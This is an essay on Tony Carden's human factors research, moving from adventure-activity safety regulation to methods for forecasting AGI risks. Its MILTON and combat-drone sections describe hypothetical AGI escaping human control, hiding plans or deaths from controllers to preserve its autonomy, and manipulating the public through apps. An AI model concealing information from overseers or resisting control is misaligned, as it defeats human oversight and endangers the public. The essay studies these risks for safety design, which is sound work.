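# Tony Carden on human factors and ergonomics methods for managing the risks of artificial general intelligence

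## Tony Carden's path from outdoor safety regulation to AGI risk

Tony Carden is an Australian safety researcher who studies how governments and industries design safety rules. He received his doctorate from the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland in 2019 for a thesis on the regulation of adventure activities such as canoeing and rock climbing. That year he also began publishing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. His papers treat AGI as not yet built. Almost all of them are co-written, and Carden is rarely the first author. The central figure among his co-authors is his thesis supervisor, Paul Salmon, who directs the university's Centre for Human Factors and Sociotechnical Systems.

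Carden came to research with practical experience in housing construction, electricity distribution, property maintenance, security, outdoor education and adventure guiding, according to WorkSafe Victoria's *Health and Safety Month 2023 presenter profiles*. WorkSafe is the state's workplace safety regulator and injury insurer, and in 2023 Carden led its Ergonomics and Human Factors Unit. He already worked there when he published *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, a study of AI-flown combat aircraft, with Salmon, McLean and colleagues in 2022. The group's 2023 study of road transport gives the university as his affiliation, so his ties to WorkSafe and the university may have overlapped.

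The group's discipline is human factors and ergonomics (HFE), which studies how people interact with the other parts of a system and designs systems for safety, performance and well-being. Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) make the general case for applying HFE to AGI in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*. Much of their reasoning starts from the idea of a sociotechnical system, in which people, organisations, rules and technology work together and the system's behaviour depends on how they interact. A school canoe trip is a small example. Its risk controls, or measures that prevent or limit harm, include buoyancy aids, a limit on the number of novices per instructor, and the law governing the company that runs the trip.

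### Looking for causes above the accident

In 2008 six students and their teacher died on a gorge walk in New Zealand. The coroner and an independent investigation found contributing factors in the conduct of the instructor, her manager, the activity centre and the local weather service, and in the country's legislation and regulation. In *Designing System Reforms*, Goode, Read and colleagues (2016) cite the case as a sign that outdoor safety research had focused too narrowly on immediate factors, namely the leader's knowledge, the supervision and the weather on the day. Natassia Goode and Salmon, who both worked on that paper, also co-wrote most of Carden's outdoor research with him.

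The theory they share comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher. Rasmussen described a work system as a series of levels: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work itself. Decisions made at the higher levels should shape practice at the lower ones, and information about the work should travel back up to inform the next decisions. He called this vertical integration. When information doesn't travel back up, people cannot see how their decisions combine with those made at other levels, and they don't notice the danger until someone is hurt.

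Rasmussen also explained how safe practice decays. Competition pushes companies towards cheaper ways of working, and people drift towards whatever takes less effort, a process he called migration. Suppose a canyoning company requires two guides for every group. In a slow season, one guide takes a small group alone and nothing goes wrong. By the next summer, using one guide is normal, although nobody decided to drop the rule. If a flood then catches a guide working alone and the company dismisses them, the next guide will still face the same pressures.

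Goode and colleagues cite analyses of deaths, near misses and everyday injuries in outdoor activities, which found multiple contributing factors. I would treat the Australian findings with some caution, because the researchers sorted the incident reports with a scheme they had built on Rasmussen's levels, and a form with spaces for the higher levels encourages people to fill them. The coroner's findings in New Zealand seem to me better evidence, since a coroner has no particular reason to start from Rasmussen's levels.

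Applying the theory is also harder than accepting it. Goode and colleagues ran workshops in which practitioners designed prevention strategies from a year of Australian incident data. The injury prevention plans all followed the core principles of systems thinking, and many improved the flow of information between levels. But most did not address migration, even though the facilitators had prepared questions about how financial and psychological pressures might gradually weaken a solution.

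### Is a guided walk a complex system?

Researchers had used these methods on space flight, aviation and rail, but some doubted that they suited anything as simple as an outdoor excursion. In *Not as simple as it looks*, Carden, Goode and Salmon (2017) addressed this doubt by comparing a typical excursion, a three-day trek, with established accounts of complex and sociotechnical systems.

They judged complexity by the criteria of the philosopher Paul Cilliers. In his account, a complex system has many components, whose interactions change over time and can have effects out of proportion to their causes. Its history affects its later behavior, it is open to its surroundings, and no component has full information about the system. The trek met these criteria. It also had features that sociotechnical theorists look for, such as rules that specify only what is necessary and people controlling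 problems at their source. They concluded that systems methods were both appropriate and necessary for improving safety on such trips.

The comparison supports calling the methods "appropriate", but it gives less support for calling them "required". Cilliers's criteria are so broad that it is hard to think of a workplace with clients, a budget and exposure to the weather that would not meet them. Meeting the criteria shows that the methods can reasonably be applied to treks, but we would need to compare outcomes to show that using them makes treks safer.

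### Work Domain Analysis and the adventure standard

The method Carden used most was Work Domain Analysis (WDA), the first phase of a family of techniques called Cognitive Work Analysis. An analyst using WDA maps a system on five levels, from its purposes down to its physical objects. The definitions below follow *Sports Organizations as Complex Systems*, a study of an elite netball organisation. The entries on the right illustrate what a map of an outdoor safety standard could contain.

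| Level | What it holds | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for, and the outside constraints on it | Safe activities, within the limits of state law |
| Values and priority measures | Criteria for judging progress towards the purposes | Injuries per thousand days of activity |
| Purpose-related functions | What the system has to do to achieve its purposes | Training leaders, planning trips |
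| Object-related processes | What the objects can do, and where their limits lie | Telling a provider how many leaders a group needs |
| Physical objects | The things and resources themselves | The standard, its guides, training materials |

The analyst then draws links between neighbouring levels. *With Crisis Comes Opportunity*, which applies the method to an Australian football club's staff, explains these links as a triad of how, what and why. If an entry is the "what", the entries linked above it show why it exists, and those linked below it show how it is achieved. Planning trips, for instance, serves safe activities and depends on somebody telling the provider how many leaders to send. The links also reveal gaps, since a purpose with little beneath it is one that the system has few means of achieving. An object with no link upwards is probably unnecessary.

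Carden's worked example dates back to 2003, when adventure providers in the state of Victoria began writing common operating standards. Other Australian states copied the model. In *Setting the standard*, Carden, Salmon and Goode (2017) judged that the process had lacked systematic rigour, and used WDA to look for weaknesses in the result. A four-year project then merged the state standards into a voluntary national one. Federal and state sports ministers endorsed it, according to Outdoors Queensland. The national standard applies to led activities with dependent participants, meaning people who rely on the leader, according to Sport and Recreation Victoria's *Victoria leads national adventure activity standards*. It comes with a core guide to good practice for all activities and separate guides for activities from angling to caving.

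Carden, Goode and Salmon (2021), in *Simplifying safety standards*, mapped the structure proposed for this standard and asked whether it could achieve its own purposes. They found too many compliance requirements, confusion between mandatory and optional ones, a lack of educational material to support the standard, and no reliable way to measure how well the system performed. On the five-level map, the missing educational material is a gap among the objects at the bottom, and the missing measure is near the top. The missing measure seems the most serious of the four problems, because without it nobody can tell whether the rest is working.

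The authors then used the map to design what they called an "ideal" structure. Some, but not all, of its key recommendations were accepted for implementation. That is a respectable result for an academic analysis, and it shows that people writing real rules found the method useful, but not that anyone is safer. To establish that, the standard's managers would need the measure of performance that the study found missing.

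A more general doubt is that the method's inventors developed it for engineered systems, where natural laws and technical limits govern what can happen. *Context and Complexity in Telemedicine Evaluation* reports the objection that it fits health care badly, because people's goals, values and shared habits drive behaviour there. Such systems are also open, so the analyst has to decide where the boundary lies. The reply is that researchers have modelled naval command, ambulance dispatch and health care with suitably adapted versions. I find this reply fair as far as it goes, but adventure regulation is also open, and two careful analysts who drew the boundary differently could find different gaps.

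### The thesis and the principles of regulation

Carden's thesis, *Regulating safety in adventure activities* (2019), widened the question from one standard to the whole system of statutes, standards, guidelines, accreditation and licensing. Deaths lead to reviews and then to reforms, but Carden found little evidence of which mechanisms work better than others, and some jurisdictions now have several that overlap.

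In *Structural reform of safety regulation for led outdoor activities* (2018), a sole-authored conference abstract, Carden described Victoria's mixture of regulatory mechanisms as possibly helpful in its parts but incoherent as a whole. He based this on a document search and interviews with providers, including outdoor education teachers. He used the same sources to build a model of the entire regulatory system, which he then took to a workshop where providers met with representatives of all the main regulatory instruments to sketch reforms.

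In *Sociotechnical systems as a framework for regulatory system design and evaluation*, Carden, Goode and colleagues (2019) applied work domain analysis (WDA) to a newly introduced set of adventure regulations. The bottom level of the analysis contained "cognitive objects" instead of physical ones. The regulations were meant to ensure safe activities, but the available functions and objects did not fully support that purpose. Carden and colleagues also wrote that there is little evidence that safety regulation in general has improved safety, and some evidence that badly integrated rules have made things worse.

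The fullest available summary of Carden's principles for better regulation is second-hand, from Viristar's *The Influence of Regulatory Regimes on Outdoor Risk Management*, written for people who manage outdoor programmes. According to Viristar, Carden holds that regulations should act mainly on management, because management's commitment to safety is the biggest factor in whether accidents happen. He also holds that rules should be generic and not specify too much, and that regulators should avoid relying on an industry to regulate itself.

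The warning about self-regulation rests on work by the regulation scholar Neil Gunningham, who found that pure self-regulation rarely achieves social objectives because an industry's interests differ from the public's. Viristar gives the example of a kayaking trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England, in March 1993. At the time, only voluntary codes covered adventure activity centres. One of the two instructors had paddled a total of 400 metres before the trip. When the group failed to return at noon, nobody at the centre raised the alarm, and four students drowned. The government later created a licensing authority for adventure activities.

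Gunningham favours a blend of self-regulation, government regulation and third-party oversight. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up its own standards body, but the body needed the government regulator's backing because it had no legal power to enforce anything. Viristar allows that self-regulation may work for large, capable companies that care about their reputations.

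Government regulation can fail too. After the 2008 gorge deaths, New Zealand introduced detailed rules for adventure activities, which required tours to the volcanic island of Whakaari to have an independent safety audit. In December 2019 the volcano erupted and 22 people died. The case against pure self-regulation is therefore better supported than the case for any particular replacement. This is roughly what one would expect, since by Carden's own account researchers in the field have hardly measured what works.

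### The move to AGI

Carden first published on AGI in January 2019, in an article for the news site The Conversation with Salmon and Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher at the University of Central Florida. They called for early action on the risks of advanced AI. That November, they presented their first conference paper on the subject, *Humanising non-human systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2019), in Canberra at the annual meeting of Australia's human factors society.

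The work grew into a three-year project with funding from the Australian Research Council. UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* describes the aim as designing and testing risk controls for the developers of AGI, the AI itself and the society around it, then giving researchers and practitioners guidelines for using them. The university says the consensus is that AGI will arrive before 2050. Its examples of existing AI are systems that each do one job, such as playing chess or driving, which is out of date now that there are general-purpose chatbots.

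In its description, the university also attributes "thoughts, worries, feelings" to future AGI systems. The safety argument doesn't depend on this, because a system with broad abilities and badly chosen goals could do a great deal of damage whether or not it felt anything. The project's case for acting early is based on AGI's expected capacity to learn, improve itself and take on tasks nobody designed it for.

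The method Carden used to study adventure guiding carries over to AGI more easily than the subject matter does. An analyst using WDA describes a system's purposes, functions and objects, which doesn't require a record of accidents. Carden had already used it to assess regulations too new to have a track record and a standard that was still a proposal. AGI is harder to analyse because the analyst must first invent a hypothetical system, whereas in Victoria Carden had documents to read and providers to interview.

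## How human factors methods could be used in building AGI

For *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock analysed Prometheus, the hypothetical AI in the short story that opens *Life 3.0* (2017), a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. They used the story in place of the working system, or the plans for one, that HFE analysts normally study.

In the story, a secretive team called the Omegas builds Prometheus, an AI whose main talent is designing better AI. *AGI achieved internally*, an annotated retelling, follows its first day. By 10 a.m. Prometheus has redesigned itself once and is still worse than a human. At 2 p.m. version 5.0 far exceeds the team's performance benchmarks, and by nightfall the Omegas have put version 10.0 to work earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Later they turn to films. *Max Tegmark's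 Prometheus*, a student's page about the book, quotes Tegmark comparing the AI to a child that can learn whatever it wants from its data. By Sunday morning Prometheus can watch a two-hour film in about a minute, and after a few hundred films it gets good at predicting reviews.

One drawback of using Prometheus as a test case is that Tegmark's machine goes from subhuman to superhuman in a day. Anyone who plans safeguards around the story also assumes that AGI will develop that fast.

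### Trying the methods on Prometheus

Salmon, Carden and Hancock sorted HFE methods into fifteen categories and concluded that all fifteen could contribute to the design of an AGI, although some methods would need extending. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) uses their list and gives four of the categories as examples: task analysis, human error identification, situation awareness analysis and mental workload assessment. The story has enough detail to try out these four.

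In task analysis, the analyst breaks a goal into smaller goals and writes down the order in which people pursue them. On the Omegas' first evening, the goal is to earn money on Mechanical Turk without attracting attention. The smaller goals are choosing jobs, completing them, submitting the work and collecting the pay. The analyst can then mark the points where a person has to approve something before Prometheus continues. But a good task analysis takes time and skill, and Prometheus went through several versions in one day, so an analysis begun in the morning would be out of date by lunch.

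Scott McLean, one of Salmon's colleagues at the University of the Sunshine Coast, raised a general version of this problem in *Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which Salmon wrote with nine co-authors. McLean wrote that most HFE methods produce a static picture and are slow to apply, so they need to become more dynamic or be combined with computer simulation. One technique he suggested is agent-based modelling, in which a program simulates many actors at once and the analyst watches what their interactions produce.

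Human error identification builds on task analysis. In a widely used method called SHERPA, the analyst asks which errors are credible at each step of the task, what their consequences would be and how someone could recover. Human Reliability, a consultancy, applies SHERPA to systems that combine people with AI. It advises first finding out how the work is actually done, including workarounds missing from the written procedures. In its example from intensive care, an AI prescribing system designed from the formal hospital rules alone could not have handled urgent medication when no doctor was immediately available.

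SHERPA applies easily to an Omega who approves a batch of work without reading it, but less well to Prometheus. Its list of errors covers steps that someone omits, mistimes or performs on the wrong object, while the AGI failure that most worries Salmon is a system that does exactly what its designers built it to do, with catastrophic results. *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, the three authors' 2019 article for The Conversation, describes a hypothetical AGI that is given the task of preventing HIV and kills everyone who carries the virus. An analyst could check each step of that plan for slips and find none, so they would also have to question the goal to catch the failure.

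Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you and what is likely to happen next. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulation and asking the operator questions. Salmon's doctorate was on a version in which the awareness belongs to a team and its equipment, so each member needs the right part of it rather than all of it. In 2023 he said it was critical to ensure that human and AGI awareness are compatible. To do this, the Omegas would have to decide what they need to know about a machine that gets through a film in a minute, and how it should report this to them.

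Mental workload assessment applies less well to AGI than the other methods do. An analyst can ask an air traffic controller to rate how demanding a shift was, or add a second task and see when performance declines. Both measures make sense for the Omegas, who have to supervise Prometheus while running their business, but it is hard to say what either would measure in Prometheus.

All fifteen categories passed the test, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers were judging their own discipline's methods. The result also doesn't show a developer with a limited budget which methods to use first. Salmon acknowledged a similar problem in 2023, when he wrote of an urgent need for clarity about which methods apply at which point in an AGI's life.

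### How much research there was to build on

*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021), which Carden did not co-write, measured how much formal research on the subject existed. In August 2020 the team searched three databases for journal articles on the risks of AI at or above human level and got 136 results. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 11 articles and added five from the reference lists.

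Half of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions. Five used some form of modelling, such as fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a disaster back through the failures that would have to combine to cause it. Two assessed existing risk management and legal standards, and one surveyed public perceptions. Only three of the 16 specified what the AGI would do. This may be the most awkward finding for an HFE analyst, because it is hard to map the tasks, people and rules around a machine without knowing what it will be used for.

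The reviewers sorted the risks into six groups: AGI escaping its owners' control, AGI with unsafe goals, unsafe development, poor ethics and values, inadequate management, and existential risk. The groups overlap because existential risk is an outcome that any of the other five could lead to.

The count of 16 also understates how much people had written, because the review left out conference papers, books and preprints, where computer scientists publish much of their best work. Its rules excluded Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book the reviewers cite repeatedly, and would have excluded *Concrete problems in AI safety* (2016), a well-known preprint on how machine learning systems go wrong. The review is good evidence that few journals had published formal risk studies of AGI, but much weaker evidence of how far AI researchers had thought about the problem.

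### Ten researchers answer three questions

The 2023 paper appeared in *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Manufacturing & Service Industries*, the journal that had published the Prometheus study. Ten researchers, including Carden, independently answered three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which HFE concepts matter most, and how HFE can help. They had a guideline of 500 words for all three answers, which the paper printed with only minor corrections. The paper is therefore a set of short opinion pieces, and is valuable mostly for their disagreements.

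In his first answer, Carden wrote that efforts to control AI risk remain mostly within computer science, led by developers who stand to profit from AI. He expected AGI to inherit the problems of existing AI, including biased training data, job losses and the concentration of wealth among the owners. He also expected it to add catastrophic risks from malicious use and from values that diverge from human ones, and self-improvement would probably magnify them. He thought researchers had neglected the hazards that could arise during the early stages of AGI development. This is his most original point, but he gave no examples of these hazards.

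Carden argued that AI will probably become general step by step, not in an instant like Prometheus. HFE analysts could therefore reassess the system each time it gained a new function, modelling how that function interacts with its surroundings and with the system's existing functions. For example, an office assistant that reads email might gain the ability to pay bills. Neither function is alarming alone, but together they would let someone empty the company's account by emailing a forged invoice.

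The work grows quickly under this scheme. Ten functions make 45 pairs to examine and twenty make 190, not counting the people and rules outside the machine. Carden expected this high volume and suggested using computing power, including AI systems, to handle it. That seems unavoidable, though someone would then have to check the AI systems' work.

Carden's answer to the third question was that HFE specialists should work with other sciences and institutions, and build their principles into both AGI and the systems around it. He called research on value alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people value) and legal constraints on owners essential but insufficient. He thought the risks could be mitigated but not eliminated, because so much money was invested in AGI. He overstated his discipline's claim when he wrote that HFE, "unlike other sciences", recognises that outcomes emerge from interactions,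 since ecologists and economists have long assumed the same.

Chris Baber of the University of Birmingham disagreed with Carden and thought alignment could not solve the problem at all. In his view, it rests on the mistaken idea that human values are quantities a machine can maximise. If designers write down a formula for what people want, the AGI may find a way round it and they will have to write another, leading to an arms race. Having the AI infer the formula by watching people doesn't help, because that still assumes a clear and consistent formula exists.

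Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University did not believe AGI was possible and saw no reason to want it. She wrote that dogs can learn to sniff out drugs or bombs but not both, and that AI that does one thing well is likewise easier to trust. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, worried more about people who think AGI has already arrived, such as Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat while the car drives itself. Her warning about misplaced trust still applies, though her description of ChatGPT as an "unquestionably narrow" application is now outdated because its successors work across many fields.

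The paper's abstract reports "broad agreement" that AGI potentially poses an existential threat, but its summary of the answers lists existential threats for six of the ten contributors. Those six were Salmon and five people who had already written about AGI with him. The three contributors who hadn't were Cooke, Cummings and Catherine Burns of the University of Waterloo, who thought the real danger was what AGI would learn from humans. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the agreement looks more like the view of one research group than of a discipline.

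They agreed more about what HFE has to offer. They most often mentioned teamwork between people and AI, situation awareness, and sociotechnical systems. Four of the ten, including Carden and Salmon, called for collaboration with AGI developers. Burns wanted HFE students to take courses in machine learning and HFE researchers to publish in computer science journals. Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton proposed borrowing from the management of industrial change by planning for likely scenarios, introducing the change in steps, monitoring it, and keeping the ability to undo it if the risks get out of control.

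### Methods made for people, applied to a machine

Much of HFE consists of designing work to reduce the harm caused by human limits, such as fatigue, forgetting and limited attention. An AGI might have none of these limits. In 2019, Salmon, Carden and Hancock made the related point that many controls on human behaviour depend on consciousness, emotion and moral values, none of which an AGI would need to cause harm.

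Gemma Read, also of the University of the Sunshine Coast, wrote in the 2023 paper that many traditional HFE concepts could become redundant, because people will probably be unable to monitor or control a superintelligent system directly, and the AGI may design its own interfaces. She expected ideas about whole systems, such as joint optimisation, to matter more than workload or usability. Joint optimisation here means developing laws and institutions alongside the technology instead of fitting the technology into old ones.

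This reply is good but incomplete. An analyst can map who does what, who tells whom and which rules apply without assuming that any participant gets tired. The people in the system will also still have ordinary limits, and somebody has to design their jobs. But such a map treats the AGI as one participant among many, and shows what it is connected to without explaining why it would choose one action over another. *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which Carden co-wrote, found that conventional safety management had never dealt with two of the kinds of risk the study identified, those from misaligned goals and those from superintelligence.

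Some ergonomists want to work on the goals themselves. *The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint*, a later preprint, treats choosing an AGI's moral compass as a problem of design constraints and draws on Cognitive Work Analysis. Baber had suggested using the same family of methods to record the values that matter in a particular field of work. Such a record is useful to a designer, but HFE depends on computer scientists to make the machine act on those values.

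Peter Hancock, Carden's co-author on the Prometheus paper, was more pessimistic. He expected an AGI to try to break any limits people set, and probably to succeed in far less time than people would need to react. If he is right about the speed, better maps won't help much once the AGI is running, so nearly all the benefit of HFE has to come beforehand.

### Is AGI too vague to design for?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is a position paper against organising the field around AGI. It argues that this emphasis makes it harder for researchers to give good answers to basic questions about what counts as good science in AI, what makes a goal worthwhile, and who gets to choose it. The argument is aimed at people who want to build AGI, but it also raises a problem for people who want to make it safe. A safety engineer needs to know what the machine does, and can't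 learn that from a term everyone understands differently.

McLean and colleagues supply some evidence for the complaint. They criticised the literature for using inconsistent terminology and failing to define what AGI would do. But they open their own article by describing AGI as expected to exceed human intelligence "in every aspect", and later use the term for any non-human agent at or above human level. A machine that only matched a competent accountant across a range of office work could meet the second description and fall far short of the first, and the two kinds of machine would need very different safeguards.

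Using Prometheus partly avoids the problem of defining AGI, because researchers can ask how the Omegas should supervise a particular machine that does paid jobs online and makes films. But the findings are about Prometheus, so someone has to argue separately that they apply to real systems.

Carden's step-by-step approach is a better answer to the vagueness of "AGI" because it hardly needs the term. If analysts reassess a system whenever it gains a function, it doesn't matter when it becomes "general". Stanton similarly thought the risk depended on how intelligent the system is and how widely it is connected, so even a superintelligence might not be a problem in a single isolated machine. Both are matters of degree that designers can consider today. The vagueness of AGI is therefore a serious objection to general statements about its risks, including several in the 2023 paper, but a much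 weaker objection to studies of a specified system.

### Whether AGI developers have taken notice

The 2023 paper said there was little evidence of HFE influencing AGI development. Salmon and colleagues had made the same complaint a year earlier in their study of combat aircraft. Salmon attributed this to people in AI safety not fully understanding what HFE specialists do, and added that the specialists would not solve the problem by talking to each other.

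Since then, the work has found some readers outside the discipline. The MIT AI Risk Repository (2024), a public collection of AI risk classifications, included the six categories from McLean's review. Defence organisations have shown more practical interest. The European Defence Agency devoted an annex on AI to human factors, with a case study to show why designers should involve many kinds of stakeholder throughout a system's life. In *A framework of human factors methods*, Salmon, King and colleagues, including one from Australia's defence science agency, set out methods for defence AI. They listed methods for the earliest stages of design as future work.

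None of these organisations trains the leading AI models. The 2025 review of human error repeats the fifteen categories with approval and discusses what HFE methods could do for AGI, but it gives no example of a developer using them. A company may employ HFE specialists without publishing their work, so the lack of public examples doesn't prove that no developer uses these methods. But on the public evidence, the 2023 complaint still looks right in 2026.

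Developers have paid some attention to safety engineering. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviewed techniques from other safety-critical industries for use by companies that are trying to build AGI. It cites a 2022 framework for analysing the hazards of AI that writes computer code, which Heidy Khlaaf and her co-authors developed at OpenAI. Hazard analysis is closely related to the methods that Carden and Salmon recommend, and a leading developer was working on it a year before they complained of being left out. HFE would add attention to the people, organisations and regulators around the model, which is the part that companies show the least sign of wanting.

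## Forecasting risks by breaking the flow of information

Few of the articles in the 2021 review had specified what an AGI would do. Two years later, in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023), Carden and seven co-authors imagined a specific AGI and looked for the ways it could cause harm. Their AGI, MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network), would manage the roads of one Australian state around 2050.

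In their scenario, the state government owns MILTON and has only just introduced it. MILTON controls self-driving vehicles, electronic signs, roadside infrastructure and surveillance systems, while cars with human drivers still share the roads. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists supervises it. MILTON's goals are to make the roads safer, make traffic more efficient, reduce environmental damage and keep the system economically sustainable.

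HFE researchers call this kind of description an envisioned world. It is detailed enough to analyse, even though the system doesn't exist. The team built theirs in three online workshops, first asking which current road transport jobs an AGI could take over. They set out the result as a Work Domain Analysis map. They also drew on a model of who controls what in Australian road transport, which Carden and most of the same people published in 2023.

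### Drawing the three networks

The team then applied Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which describes a system as three linked networks of tasks, agents and information. Analysts had already used it to study air traffic control and submarine control rooms. Carden and five co-authors drew MILTON's networks in a two-day workshop.

The task network has five broad tasks: operating the road system, monitoring it, operating the AGI, managing the AGI, and managing public relations. The team divided these into 37 sub-tasks. Humans monitor only the management of the AGI. The six analysts linked two tasks if they would happen together or in sequence, or if one would affect or depend on the other.

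The second network contains 33 agents, including MILTON, cyclists, the police, insurers, smartphone apps and the state government. The third contains 41 pieces of information that tasks and agents use, such as traffic status, complaints from the public and MILTON's plans.

The team measured how closely connected each network is by calculating its density, the number of links present divided by the number possible. Links have a direction, so a network of *n* items can have *n* × (*n* − 1) of them. Five tasks allow 5 × 4 = 20 links. The team found 15, which gives a density of 15/20 = 0.75. In a network this dense, a fault in one task quickly affects the others. For example, if MILTON monitors the roads badly, it will also operate them badly.

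Four team members then combined the networks into tables showing what information must pass along each link. Carden and the other three authors reviewed the tables.

### Breaking the links

EAST Broken Links (EAST-BL) turns this description into a risk assessment. The analyst goes through the tables, supposes that each piece of information fails to arrive, and records the harm that could follow. Scott McLean did this for MILTON, Salmon checked the output, and the other authors reviewed it.

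In one ordinary example, MILTON fails to send records of crashes and injuries to vehicle manufacturers, who then can't use them to design safer vehicles, leaving passengers with less protection. The state government needs the same data to notice new kinds of crash. Suppose two makes of self-driving car keep colliding at roundabouts because each predicts that the other will give way. Without the data, the government would have no reason to change its road safety policy. A similar problem exists today, because police often write crash reports for legal purposes and leave out information that would help prevent future crashes.

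A broken link between MILTON and its human controllers is more serious. The controllers need to know its plans to compare them with what they programmed it to do. Elsewhere in the study, the authors suggest that MILTON might decide to remove human drivers from the roads, for instance by influencing insurers to raise their premiums. Controllers could stop this plan if they saw it, but otherwise they would know only that premiums were rising.

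The authors acknowledge that MILTON might withhold such information deliberately, for example hiding a rise in deaths to avoid losing some of its autonomy. But the table entry for a missing plan is the same whether MILTON concealed it or a server failed, and the two cases need very different remedies. The risk of deliberate concealment has also become less hypothetical. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that its tests show a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

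McLean's analysis produced 141 risks from the task network and 222 from the agent network, or 363 in all. Brandon King, another of the authors, sorted them by the goals they threatened and added categories for those that fitted none of MILTON's four goals.

| Category | Task network | Agent network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
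| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| MILTON leaving human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The columns add up to 488 entries for 363 risks because one risk can belong to several categories.

The 73 public relations risks are the most unexpected result. The authors argue that if MILTON fails to tell people how well it is meeting its goals, people may distrust it, and the government may have to remove it. They present this as a risk that earlier AGI research had missed. It is a risk to MILTON, but whether it is also a risk to the public depends on whether the distrust is justified, because removing a bad traffic system would make people safer.

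### What the 363 risks are worth

The total number of risks is a poor measure of how dangerous MILTON would be, because it depends on how finely the analysts drew the networks. They kept the tasks broad to keep the analysis manageable. If they had treated the 37 sub-tasks as separate tasks, the number of possible links would have risen from 20 to 1,332, and the number of risks would probably have risen steeply too.

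The study also gives no estimate of how likely or severe any risk is, so a government with money to fix ten problems couldn't use the list to choose them. For example, a freight company budgeting badly because it lacks cost data counts as one risk, and so does controllers not knowing what MILTON is planning.

Some of the findings follow almost automatically from the method. The paper calls the harm to MILTON's learning and self-improvement a core finding. King labelled risks according to whether they would hold back improvements to MILTON, to the road system or to both, and the counts for these labels add up to 362 of the 363 risks, so being labelled in this way doesn't help to tell one risk from another. The paper concedes that it may seem obvious that MILTON would perform worse with missing data, but argues that AI risk research has rarely examined what an AGI would need to know in a particular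 field of work. This is a fair defence of the tables, which contain that detail, but a weaker defence of the general finding.

The paper also describes the agent network as including only links between MILTON and other agents, which is inconsistent with the reported results. With 32 other agents and information flowing both ways, such a network could have at most 64 links and a density of about 0.06. The paper reports 546 links and a density of 0.51, which fits a network where any of the 33 agents can be linked to any other (33 × 32 = 1,056 possible links). The scores for individual agents also fit this kind of network, since they imply that MILTON sends information to 19 agents and receives it from 12, while the police send it to 26.

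The team most likely drew the whole network, calculated its density, and then broke only MILTON's links. All the examples of agent risks they print involve one of those links. If so, the 222 risks are still valid, but the team described their network wrongly. It would also mean that nobody looked for harm from breaking the other links, such as those between self-driving cars and cyclists. The team acknowledge that leaving out interactions between other agents hides some risks, and say they present only a subset, but their conclusion calls the analysis "comprehensive".

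A bigger gap is that EAST-BL covers only missing information, not information that arrives but is false. Unlike a blank screen, which would alarm MILTON's controllers, a false plan would reassure them. The study also leaves out cyberattacks.

Some of the dangers the authors discuss don't involve a broken link. They noticed that MILTON would probably have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians, and would have to reach them through apps and the media. Personal apps scored highest of all the agents on every measure of connectedness. The authors worry that MILTON could use these channels to manipulate people, perhaps with a campaign against human drivers. Drawing the networks helped the team see this danger, but breaking links would not have revealed it, because the manipulation depends on links that work well.

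Nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. The authors defend this by noting that some of them developed EAST and EAST-BL, and that the team has long experience of road safety research. They add that nobody is known to be building an AGI to manage roads, so no experts on such a system exist. The first two points are good reasons to think they applied the method competently, but people who invented a method are not the best judges of its results. The third is only partly convincing, because traffic controllers could have checked what information road managers need, and AI researchers could have said whether the account of MILTON's abilities made sense.

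The study is more useful as a source of questions for designers than as a forecast. An engineer can do little with the general worry that AGI might escape human control. McLean and colleagues break that worry down into specific information that controllers need to receive, including MILTON's behaviour, its plans, the courses of action it has simulated, its awareness of its situation and the reasons for its decisions. A designer can ask how each of these will reach the controllers and how they would know if it stopped arriving, which would be worth doing even if the figure of 363 were wrong.

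### The combat drone study

The group also studied an imaginary uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by AGI. In a 2022 conference paper, Salmon and colleagues used WDA Broken Nodes (WDA-BN), in which the analyst supposes that entries on a Work Domain Analysis map fail and asks what harm could follow. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) then applied three methods to the same kind of aircraft. Both papers concluded that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of other things the system is meant to protect, or becomes too intelligent for people to manage, rather than when it performs poorly.

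WDA-BN is well suited to finding the first of these, because its map includes values as well as equipment. If the map of a combat aircraft lists both "destroy enemy air defences" and "avoid civilian deaths", the analyst can break the second while leaving the first intact, and ask what the aircraft would do. EAST-BL would identify the same danger only indirectly, for example by supposing that the rules protecting civilians never reached the AGI. If the aircraft had the rules but disregarded them, there would be no broken link for the analyst to find.

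In the full study, which appeared in *Applied Ergonomics* in 2024, Salmon and colleagues combined WDA-BN with EAST-BL and sorted the risks into five categories:

- sub-optimal performance, where the system does its job badly
- goal alignment, where it pursues goals that conflict with what people want
- super-intelligence, where it becomes too capable for people to manage
- over-control, where control is too tight
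- enfeeblement, where people lose abilities by relying on the machine

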